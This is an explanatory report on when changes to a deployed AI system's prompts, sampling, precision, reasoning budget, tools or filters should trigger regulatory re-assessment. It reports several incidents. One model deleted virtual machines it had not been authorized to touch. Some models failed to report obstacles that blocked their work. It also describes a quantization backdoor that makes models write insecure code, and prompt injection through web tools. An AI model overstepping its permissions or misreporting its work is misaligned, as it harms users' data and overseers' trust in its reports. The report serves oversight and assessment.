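# When a change of inference configuration should trigger regulatory re-assessment of an AI system

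## What inference configuration is and what a re-assessment involves

An AI system in use, such as a chatbot or a tool that scores loan applications, consists of a trained model and the software and settings around it. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed between releases. Nearly everything else can change from day to day, including the standing instructions, how long the model may reason before it answers, which tools it can call, what the filters block, and how precisely the machines do the arithmetic. Inference means running a trained model, and these settings together form the system's inference configuration.

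Many AI systems reach the public only after an assessment under a law or the developer's own rules. The assessor tests the system as it is configured at the time. If the operator later changes the configuration, the weights stay the same but the system's behaviour may change. A re-assessment repeats all or part of the original evaluation. Existing rules are often vague about whether a change of configuration alone requires one.

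Such changes are ordinary. Anthropic made three to its coding assistant, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn. On April 16 it added a line to the standing instructions that capped the length of answers. Users complained for weeks that the product had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to these three changes. The underlying weights never changed, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The effects were mostly an annoyance in a coding assistant, but similar changes to a system that drafts X-ray reports or screens loan applicants would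 raise the legal question of whether it needs re-assessment.

### From trained weights to a running system

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, a network of simple connected units processes a very large body of text and other data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. Post-training adjusts the weights further with smaller, more selective data. The result is a model but not yet a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

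Following one request through such a system shows the layers of configuration. When a person types a question, software places a *system prompt* in front of it before the model receives it. This is a standing text in which the operator sets out the model's role, tone and limits. The software may also search a *retrieval source*, such as a store of company documents or clinical guidelines, and add the passages that match. The operator can update that store at any time without changing the model.

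The model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a raw score z for every candidate token, and *sampling settings* determine how the software picks among them. The best-known setting is temperature, T. The probability of picking candidate i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all candidates, so a low temperature nearly always yields the top-scoring token and a high one makes the others more likely. A classifier, which sorts cases instead of writing text, has a simpler setting called the *decision threshold*. It computes a score for each case and flags the case if the score passes the threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves the model itself unchanged but catches more true cases and raises more false alarms.

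Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. The *reasoning budget* limits how much they write, often through an effort setting that the operator or user picks. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that "the longer the model thinks, the better the output", though longer reasoning takes more time and money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Raising the reasoning budget is therefore now one of the main ways to make a system more capable.

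*Tools* let the model take actions such as searching the web or running a program. The model produces a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. *Scaffolding* is the code that manages this loop and supplies memory and plans. A *filter* may then block or rewrite the answer. Two services can run the same model with different filters. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documented that, for the same GPT-5 models, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own programming interface does not.

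Two layers lie beneath these settings: *numerical precision*, the number of bits used for each weight, and *serving software*, which turns the model's mathematics into instructions for particular chips. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that programmers' choices at this level can alter numerical results even when the stored model is identical. The same stack also contains routing rules, which determine which version of a model answers each customer. A change to these rules can switch customers to a model with different weights under the same product name, so it can change more than the configuration.

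### Why quantization is a borderline case

Quantization means serving a model at lower precision, which saves memory and speeds up answers. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Quantization tools divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale, so that the 16 levels fit the weights in that block more closely, but most weights still differ slightly from their trained values.

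Quantization can fairly be described either as a change to the model's weights or as a step in serving the model. Abraham and Bucknall put it in the "model layer" of a deployed system, next to further training, and keep prompts, filters, retrieval, tools, routing and inference budgets in a separate "system layer". Cesarano and Monperrus discuss it among the steps of serving a model, but describe the result as a derived artifact that keeps the original's name. The operator teaches the model nothing new, usually wants its behaviour to stay the same, and can go back to the original file. But the deployed weights differ from those the assessor tested, and a simple comparison of the two files would show this.

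It is more useful to count quantization as a change of configuration, because it involves no learning and companies that host other developers' models can do it on their own. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, discloses the precision at which it serves each model. Even then, a rule that exempts systems whose "weights have not changed" is ambiguous until its drafters specify whether they mean the weights as trained or as served.

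### A vocabulary for changes

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) make the most thorough attempt to name these changes in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. They classify 48 ways of altering an existing model and describe each by what it changes, why, with what data, for how long, in how much of the model's structure, and in what type of model. They argue that an auditor who reads a change log entry such as "the model was fine-tuned on recent hospital data" cannot tell whether the base weights changed, whether the change is permanent, or whether new guidelines went into the weights or into a document store.

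The most important feature of a configuration change is how long it lasts. A user's question affects one session. A production system prompt or retrieval store also leaves the weights unchanged, but the operator maintains it from day to day and it affects every user. Afdideh and colleagues call such components "version-persistent" and treat an update to one as a change to the system. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to draft radiology reports. The hospital has trained a small add-on to the weights on 5,000 of its own reports, connected the model to a store of clinical guidelines, and written system prompts that enforce a report template. Afdideh and colleagues judge the trained add-on a strong candidate for legal scrutiny as a modification under the EU AI Act. They are much less definite about the guidelines and the template, which shape the same reports without changing any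 weights. They write that existing change-control frameworks "do not always state clearly" how to treat updates to such artifacts, but they still recommend documenting a quarterly guideline update.

The taxonomy leaves out output filters and post-processing rules, which would include many decision thresholds, though Afdideh and colleagues stress that regulators may still care about them. It also classes extra reasoning as a change that ends with the session. This suits a single long answer to a hard question but fits poorly when an operator raises the default reasoning budget for all users, because that setting persists just as a system prompt does. Afdideh and colleagues also state that a change's place in the taxonomy does not settle its legal outcome, since the same retrieval set-up can have different consequences in customer support and in clinical decisions.

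### What an assessment certifies

An assessment supports the claim that a specific set of weights, run in a specific configuration, passed a set of tests against a given standard for a given purpose. The assessed configuration is the exact combination of weights and settings that the assessor examined. Once the operator departs from it, the claim may well still be true, but it no longer follows automatically, and someone has to give a reason for believing it.

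Read strictly, a claim that narrow would stop applying whenever a prompt was edited. Assessors can avoid this by testing a range of configurations. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI models. In its chapter on the riskiest models, signatories recognise that risk assessment should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the other software into which a model may be integrated, and the computing resources available at inference. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code's appendix on testing, under which evaluators should match the model's expected context of use and might adapt, among other things, its reasoning time, scaffolding, tools and prompts. How much a later change matters depends partly on how wide a range the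 evaluators tested. For example, the existing evidence covers a tenfold increase in a product's reasoning budget if they already tested the model at that budget, but not if they tested it only at the default.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The original assessment is therefore not a guarantee, and a re-assessment has the same weakness.

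### Four responses to a change

"Re-assess or don't" is too coarse a choice. An operator who changes a configuration can respond in four ways, which differ greatly in cost.

The least demanding response to a change is to record it. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires technical documentation that covers relevant changes over the system's life. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into questions for the provider, such as when the change was made, who was responsible and what justified it. It also includes the harder question of how the provider distinguishes relevant changes from minor ones.

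The next form of re-assessment is limited testing, in which the operator reruns only the parts of the evaluation that the change could plausibly affect. After its problems in the spring, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to continuing to remove lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. The case also shows that a poor choice of tests can miss problems. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the damage.

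An operator may instead have to update the report that sets out the risks and the reasons for accepting them. Signatories of the EU Code, for instance, submit a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The operator can support the update with new tests or with an argument that the old ones still apply.

The last response is to repeat the full assessment or submission. For high-risk systems under EU law, this means a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a sufficiently important modification creates a "new" system, which needs its own assessment. For a medical device in the United States, repeating the process means another submission to the regulator.

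Only repeated testing, whether limited or full, strictly counts as re-assessment. Records and report updates still matter because without them nobody can tell later which configuration the tests covered.

### Six sample changes

Rules on this subject are abstract, so it helps to apply each of them to the same cases. In all six cases below, the party that obtained the original assessment changes a setting to one the assessment did not cover, without retraining the model or changing the system's stated purpose. The figures are illustrative.

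1. **The system prompt is rewritten.** The operator replaces the standing instructions with new ones on tone, length and what to decline.
2. **A sampling setting or decision threshold is altered.** A text generator's temperature goes from 0.2 to 0.8, or a classifier starts flagging cases at a score of 0.3 where it used to wait for 0.5.
3. **The model is served at lower precision.** The operator moves from 16-bit to 4-bit weights to save money.
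4. **The reasoning budget is raised tenfold.** The model may now write 40,000 tokens of reasoning per answer instead of 4,000.
5. **A web or code tool is added.** A model that could only write text can now search the internet or run programs.
6. **An output filter is loosened.** The filter stops fewer answers, while the model behind it produces the same ones as before.

These changes have different effects. A larger reasoning budget and a new tool can make the system more capable, which is usually why operators want them. Loosening the filter removes a safeguard without adding capability. Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another. Operators hope that quantization will have no noticeable effect, and the purpose of a test would be to check this. A rewritten prompt could have almost any of these effects, or none. A single measure, such as the amount of computation involved, is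 therefore unlikely to sort the six changes sensibly.

### The question and the rules that bear on it

The question of when existing rules require a re-assessment after a change of configuration is separate from the question of when they should. A rule may require a costly procedure for a harmless edit, or require nothing for a change that makes a system considerably more dangerous.

Five bodies of rules matter most:

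- The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment and certain later modifications to trigger a new one; for credit scoring, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the date from which the high-risk obligations apply.
- The same Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and under the Code of Practice, as the Georgetown research centre CSET describes it, the riskiest models go through a risk management process before release and before any significant update.
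- In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and can authorize a list of future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.
- Frontier safety frameworks are the rules that developers of the most capable models publish for themselves on how to assess and limit severe risks; 12 companies issued or revised one in 2025.
- Some US states have begun to turn parts of those company frameworks into legal duties.

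## How far configuration alone changes what a system does

The effects of configuration changes range from nothing measurable to letting a model finish attacks that it could not finish before. Researchers have studied computation per task in detail, but much of what the public knows about prompts and serving software comes from companies' explanations of what went wrong.

### More computation per task

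The most careful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens per task than published tests usually allow. A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, software replaced the earlier steps with a summary. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half of those runs it received feedback on whether its submissions were correct.

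The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the largest budget that McFadyen and colleagues allowed. Where testers use a range, the usual budget shown is its upper end.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
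| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

Two benchmarks gained about 12 points, though the margins of error are almost as large as the gains and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. The other three barely changed. For the software benchmarks, this is partly because testers already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from one million tokens to ten million. The effect of a tenfold increase can therefore be large or very small, depending on the starting budget.

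On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a medical chatbot operator who multiplied the token budget would probably pay more for answers of the same quality.

Larger token budgets improve performance much more in cybersecurity. AISI ran ten models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A longer exercise called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

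AISI describes the success rate on its cyber tasks as roughly logarithmic in the token budget, meaning that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. With n tokens, the success rate is about a + b·log₂(n), so a tenfold increase in tokens adds about 3.3b percentage points. The samples are too small to estimate b precisely, and the gains must level off eventually because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

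*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also finds diminishing returns. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving over the whole range, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens produced a smaller gain than the last. The paper scores solutions in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making independent fresh attempts gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. One long attempt gains more than that at first, but less as the token count grows.

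The number of attempts a model gets is also a setting that affects its capability. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, twenty tries give a 64% chance. The extra tries help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A user can run an exploit to see whether it works, but would have to guess which of twenty pieces of medical advice is right.

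McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right and 9.3 points when it was not. Their scoring also gives credit if any submission in a run was correct. On HealthBench the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a patient who saw only the last answer would miss much of the apparent gain.

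None of these experiments exactly matches the fourth sample change, which raises reasoning to 40,000 tokens per answer. AISI varied the total token budget for a whole run, including tool use. In the five-benchmark experiment, it fixed the reasoning allowance at 16,000 tokens per model call, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. More reasoning may therefore stop helping well before 40,000 tokens when a model answers a question in one go. The total budget matters more for an agent that works for hours, so the cyber results are a better guide in that case.

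### Why one score at one setting misleads

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task requires thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. When a model fails a long task under a small budget, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or ran out of tokens.

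The token budget affects the capability figures that policymakers see. AISI often reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For frontier models on cyber tasks, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, with no change to the weights. Newer models also gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

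AISI says it used the low cap because success rates on its narrow tasks are otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon, and because a common cap keeps models comparable. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a poor basis for certifying that a model cannot do something, which a safety assessment often has to establish.

Developers have begun to report curves instead of single numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of the model, plots performance against reasoning effort. For SEC-Bench Pro, a set of 183 known vulnerabilities in browser engines, it plots first-try success against the number of tokens the model writes. It does the same for ExploitGym, where the model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, under time limits of two hours and six hours.

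A curve of scores across effort levels can show whether a later configuration change would take a model past a warning threshold, which a single score cannot. OpenAI sets such thresholds for several tests. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, for example, the threshold is 54%, the level of a strong human expert, and the best GPT-5.6 model scored 43.5%. If the curve stays below the threshold at every effort level tested, the operator can raise the default effort within that range and still rely on the old test.

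Even a full curve covers only the settings the testers tried. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities" and lists longer runs, other prompts and different scaffolding as ways to elicit more capability from the model. The curves also don't cover tools that did not exist when OpenAI drew them.

### Effort and conduct

More reasoning can change how a model behaves as well as how much it can do. OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

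OpenAI suspects that the cause is partly Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which its staff use widely. It also saw stronger effects under system prompts that stress persistence. Such incidents remained rare. The evidence that reasoning effort contributes to them is fairly weak, because OpenAI compared two different models and did not report an experiment that varied effort alone. Still, if the suspicion is right, the fourth sample change could make a system both more capable and more likely to exceed its instructions, and a capability test would not detect the second effect.

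Higher effort does not always help with the task either. When OpenAI had its models retrain small open models, those doing the retraining at higher effort sometimes optimized too narrowly for the evaluation, which hurt the result. However, a second model that monitors the reasoning generally detects misbehaviour better when the reasoning is longer.

Lowering the effort also has drawbacks. In Anthropic's internal tests of Claude Code, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that when users complained, Boris Cherny, who leads the product, said the company had responded to feedback that Claude was using too many tokens. Anthropic then added notices and a selector so that people could switch back, and in April it restored the higher setting. Most users had stayed on the default, so a default can determine how most people experience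 a system even when they are free to change it.

### Instructions

The best-known prompt failures happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorization, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts.

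In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the model, which was active for about 16 hours and restored old instructions. Under these instructions, the bot was to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not be afraid to offend the politically correct. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause. Outsiders could not compare Grok with and without the update, so this explanation rests on the company's word. If it is accurate, a few lines of text were enough to make a mass-market product produce extremist content.

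Most prompt edits change a system's behavior far less. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic later found that both models it tested scored 3% lower on one evaluation, a drop that is easy to miss.

This case counts against Cesarano and Monperrus's distinction between prompt templates, whose behaviour they say people can infer by reading them, and model weights, whose behaviour they say people cannot. Anyone can read a word limit, but it is much harder to foresee that it would make the model worse at programming, because its effect depends on the weights that process it. Comparing the old and new prompts shows what the operator intended, but only testing can show how the model responds to the change.

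Prompts can also contain safeguards. OpenAI deployed earlier models with extra instructions against overwriting users' files, and with GPT-5.6 it tried to train the same caution into the weights. It still uses the system message to set the policy on when a model must ask for confirmation, partly so that it can update the policy quickly. An operator who rewrites such a prompt to make the model friendlier may delete a safeguard without noticing.

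A more recent example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026. In two tests, the new models were more likely than their predecessor to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Because this improvement comes from Codex's configuration, another product that runs the same weights without those instructions does not automatically get it.

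Changes to prompts can also mislead testers by making answers longer. HealthBench graders award points for each useful item in an answer, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI now corrects for length, which lowered GPT-5.1's score on the main version of the test from 64.2 to 50.9. An instruction to write longer answers could therefore raise an uncorrected score without improving the advice.

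### Sampling, precision and serving software

The formula for temperature shows how large an effect the second sample change can have. Suppose that two candidate tokens differ by 1 in raw score and no other candidate comes close. The odds that the model picks the higher-scoring token are exp(1/T) to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the odds are about 148 to 1, and the model picks the lower-scoring token less than 1% of the time. At 0.8, the odds are 3.5 to 1, and it picks the lower-scoring token more than one time in five. A long answer contains many such choices, so its text will vary much more from run to run at the higher temperature, which can help an operator who generates many answers and keeps the best.

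Applying a decision threshold to a score involves no randomness, so an operator who kept the scores and true outcomes from the original assessment can count the errors at a new threshold without running the model again.

Average losses in accuracy from quantization are usually small. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 family of open models. Using 8-bit floating-point numbers caused no measurable loss of accuracy, well-tuned 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3%, and models with 4-bit weights did about as well as those with 8-bit integers. On this evidence, many operators who make the third sample change will see little difference.

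Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* that compressed models often kept nearly the same accuracy even though some answers flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. This may not matter for a chatbot, but in a system that screens loan applicants it means that some people get a different decision even though the overall error rate stays the same.

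Safety behaviour needs a separate check. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once quantized. This was a deliberate attack, which an honest operator would encounter only in a tampered model. But it proves that a model can pass a safety test at 16 bits and fail the same test at 4 bits. All three studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may tolerate compression better or worse.

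Faults in serving software can do more damage than a planned change in precision. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude models. The first sent requests to the wrong servers. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on Anthropic's status page, dates the earliest degradation of Claude Sonnet 4 to August 5 and its worsening to August 29. The routing error affected 16% of that model's requests at its peak on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

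The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and of Sonnet 4 for about nine. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates the model's operations for a chip. It affected the step that finds the highest-scoring candidate tokens, so in effect it changed sampling by accident. It degraded the smaller Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

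Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip and, as InfoQ notes, holds them to strict standards of equivalence. But the company conceded that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. User complaints helped it isolate the bugs. Anthropic did not describe any of the three bugs as making its models more dangerous. They made the models less reliable, but not equally for everyone. Two customers who asked the same model the same question on the same day could get answers of different quality.

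### Tools and scaffolding

Tools produce the largest jump in any of these studies. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific ideas. It compares models that answer directly with the same models working as agents, which can use tools to search a frozen set of documents from before the outcomes were known. On the Faculty family of tasks, accuracy rose from near zero to roughly two-thirds. The effect varied greatly between task families, so a developer cannot assume a gain of that size on other tasks.

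Scaffolding limits also matter. When *Proof of Time* raised an agent's message limit from 15 to 50, most models improved a great deal. Claude models gained the most, and GPT models tended to level off earlier. An assessor who tested one model with a new tool could not safely assume that another model would gain the same amount.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. These figures are dated because they describe much weaker models. They also include fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

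Scaffolding can also make a system perform worse. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning meant that the model continued tasks without a record of why it had started them. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The faulty code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of test. Because the bug affected only some sessions, Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

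A new tool brings risks that no test of the old configuration could have covered. A model that only writes text cannot delete a virtual machine. A model that reads web pages can encounter instructions that an attacker has planted there, a technique known as prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks through search and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them much better than GPT-5.2, scoring 0.910 out of 1 compared with 0.568. Even so, an operator who adds web search to either model takes on a risk that the text-only version did not have.

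### Filters

Developers often test what a model can do with its filters switched off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, disabled the biology content filters when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs its tests for disallowed content on the model alone. Loosening a filter later therefore does not affect the validity of these results, but it undermines the claim that dangerous output rarely reaches a user, which is a different part of the case for deployment.

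A small change to a good filter can matter more than it seems to. OpenAI reports that in an early test its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that expert testers wrote while attempting tasks related to new biological threats, and missed 6.5%. A looser setting that caught 87% would miss twice as many.

Refusals give a rough idea of how much knowledge a barrier can hold back. On a set of questions about the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 83.8% when it counted them as correct. The higher figure is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. The refusals came from the model itself, not an external filter. There are far fewer public measurements of what happens when an operator loosens a production filter, even though this is the sample change that affects safety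 most directly.

### Capability, reliability and safeguards

The six sample changes could invalidate different parts of an assessment. The table gives a judgement for each, with the least evidence for the entries on filters and on quantization's effect on safety.

| Sample change | Can it raise capability? | Does it alter reliability? | Can it weaken safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt rewritten | Somewhat | Yes, sometimes severely | Yes, if the old prompt contained any |
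| Sampling setting or threshold altered | Slightly, if the operator draws many answers | Yes, this is the main effect | Only if the classifier is itself a safeguard |
| Lower precision | No | Usually a little | Possibly |
| Reasoning budget raised tenfold | Yes, most where the model can check its own work | Yes, in either direction | Possibly, through overreach at high effort |
| Web or code tool added | Yes, sometimes greatly | Yes | Yes, through planted instructions |
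| Output filter loosened | No, but users can reach more of it | Little | Yes, this is the main effect |

The configuration changes in the table can interact. Anthropic found that its word limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", and OpenAI saw more overreach when high effort was combined with a prompt that encouraged persistence. A larger token budget also helps a model more when it has a tool for checking its work. Two changes that are each harmless when tested alone may therefore together produce a system that behaves differently from the one the assessor approved.

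## Recording the assessed configuration and testing a change against it

Because settings interact, an operator cannot look up the effect of a change in a list of past results. The operator has to compare the new combination of settings with the one the assessor approved, in seven steps:

1. Write down the assessed configuration.
2. Classify the proposed change: which setting it alters, how long it lasts, and whether it is meant to affect what the system can do.
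3. Predict which findings of the original assessment the change could invalidate.
4. Rerun the tests behind those findings.
5. Compare the results, using a margin set beforehand.
6. Decide whether to accept the change, reject it or go on to a fuller assessment.
7. Record the tests and the decision, including for changes that failed.

The order matters. An operator who already knows the results can easily find a set of tests, or a margin, that the change passes.

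### The configuration record

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim about reliability holds only for a specified version of a system, used by specified people for specified tasks. Zhao counts the weights, system prompt, sampling, retrieval, filters, permissions, caching and routing as part of the version. A usable record also needs details of the hardware and the tests.

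| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision, and a digest of the weights as served |
| Instructions | Full text of the system prompt and any templates |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature, decision thresholds, effort setting, token limits, attempts allowed |
| Tools and scaffolding | Each tool, its permissions, step limits and software version |
| Retrieval | A dated copy or version number of the document store |
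| Filters | Version, thresholds, and which traffic passes through them |
| Serving | Software version, type and number of chips, batch sizes, caching, routing rules |
| Tests | Prompts, dates, number of runs, interface used, scoring rules and judge |
| Intended use | Who uses the system, for which tasks, in what proportions |

A digest is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file does. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* uses digests to identify each version of a credit agent's instructions and tools. Each log entry also contains the previous entry's digest, so anyone who checks the log can detect deleted or reordered entries.

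An operator can use such a log to prove which configuration it approved, but not that the system will keep behaving the same way, because a company that hosts the model can change it while the instructions stay the same. The paper recommends pinning the model version, recording what the tools returned, and regularly running a small set of fixed prompts to catch changes. An operator who rents a model cannot compute a digest of its weights and has to rely on what the host discloses, which is often little.

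The judge, meaning the person, program or model that scores the answers, needs its own version number. Zhao points out that a new scoring procedure can change the measured reliability of a system that has not changed. OpenAI's correction for answer length on HealthBench had this effect.

### When the tested system is not the deployed one

A complete record of the assessed configuration is of little use if the tests ran on a different one. Just before the November 2026 US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The story drew on a study of seven chatbots by the Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026),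 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through its developer interface rather than the website voters use. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers on the two and found them similar. Making that comparison was the right response, but it was internal, so outsiders cannot judge how close the match was. Anthropic also said it had recently updated the website's default instructions on voting advice. Even results from the website may therefore apply to a version that voters no longer see.

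The interface matters in election tests because good answers depend on current information. Anthropic gave its models more than 600 prompts about the midterms and counted how often they searched the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Testing the same weights without the search tool would mostly measure what the models learned in training.

The running configuration can also differ from the assessed one within the developer's own operations. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic risk report which found that the company's bioweapon filters had been inactive for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. The company downgraded its February verdict as a result. An entry of "filters: on" would not have caught this, so the filter field needs to specify which traffic the filters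 cover.

The easiest protection is to test through the same route that users take. If that is impractical, the tester can first run the same sample of prompts through both routes and publish the differences.

### Predicting what a change could invalidate

A configuration change often puts at risk findings that the operator did not set out to change. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, give a hypothetical example. A medical adviser correctly tells users to seek immediate help in 90% of urgent cases. Its operator adds a prompt to make it reason step by step, and the figure falls to 20%. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, this counts as a change in behaviour, but a test of general medical knowledge might not detect it.

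For the six sample changes, a reasonable first prediction looks like this:

| Sample change | Findings most at risk | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt rewritten | Refusals, and any safeguard the old prompt contained | Behaviour tests, with both prompts on the same questions |
| Sampling setting or threshold altered | Error rates and consistency | For a threshold, a recount of stored scores; for temperature, several runs of each prompt |
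| Lower precision | Individual decisions, refusals | The original accuracy and safety tests, compared case by case |
| Reasoning budget raised tenfold | Any finding that the model cannot do something | Dangerous-capability tests at the new limit, and agent tasks that count unauthorized actions |
| Web or code tool added | The same, plus resistance to planted instructions | New tests, since no old result covers the tool |
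| Output filter loosened | The share of dangerous requests blocked | Attack prompts sent through the whole system |

The comparison differs between these rows. For a change that should be harmless, such as lower precision, the operator needs to know whether the system got worse. For a larger reasoning budget or a new tool, improvement may be the problem, so the operator needs to know whether the system has crossed a danger threshold. Showing that the new version is no worse than the old one does not establish whether it has crossed that threshold.

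### Why one run is not a comparison

The same prompt often produces different answers at a temperature of zero, even though the software always picks the highest-scoring token at that setting.

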